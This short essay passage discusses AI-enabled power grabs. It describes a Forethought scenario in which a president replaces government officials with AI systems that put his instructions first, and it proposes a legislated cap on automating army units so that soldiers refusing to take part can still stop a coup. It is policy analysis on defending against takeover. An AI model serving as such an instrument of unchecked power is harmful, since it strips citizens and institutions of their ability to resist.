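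In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems will replace officials across the government and put his instructions first. The press protests and officials resign, but the courts let him go ahead. Because the plan is already public, reporters would have nothing to uncover. His opponents would have to persuade the public and then win an election, where his ability to reach voters could matter more than their evidence.

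A legislature can make such changes easier to challenge by setting a legal limit in advance. It could, for example, forbid the army to automate more than 5% of its units without a new vote. In the simple model above, soldiers could still stop a coup at that limit by refusing to take part, but only if nearly all of them refused. Automating another unit without a vote would be illegal, and one leaked purchase order could prove it.
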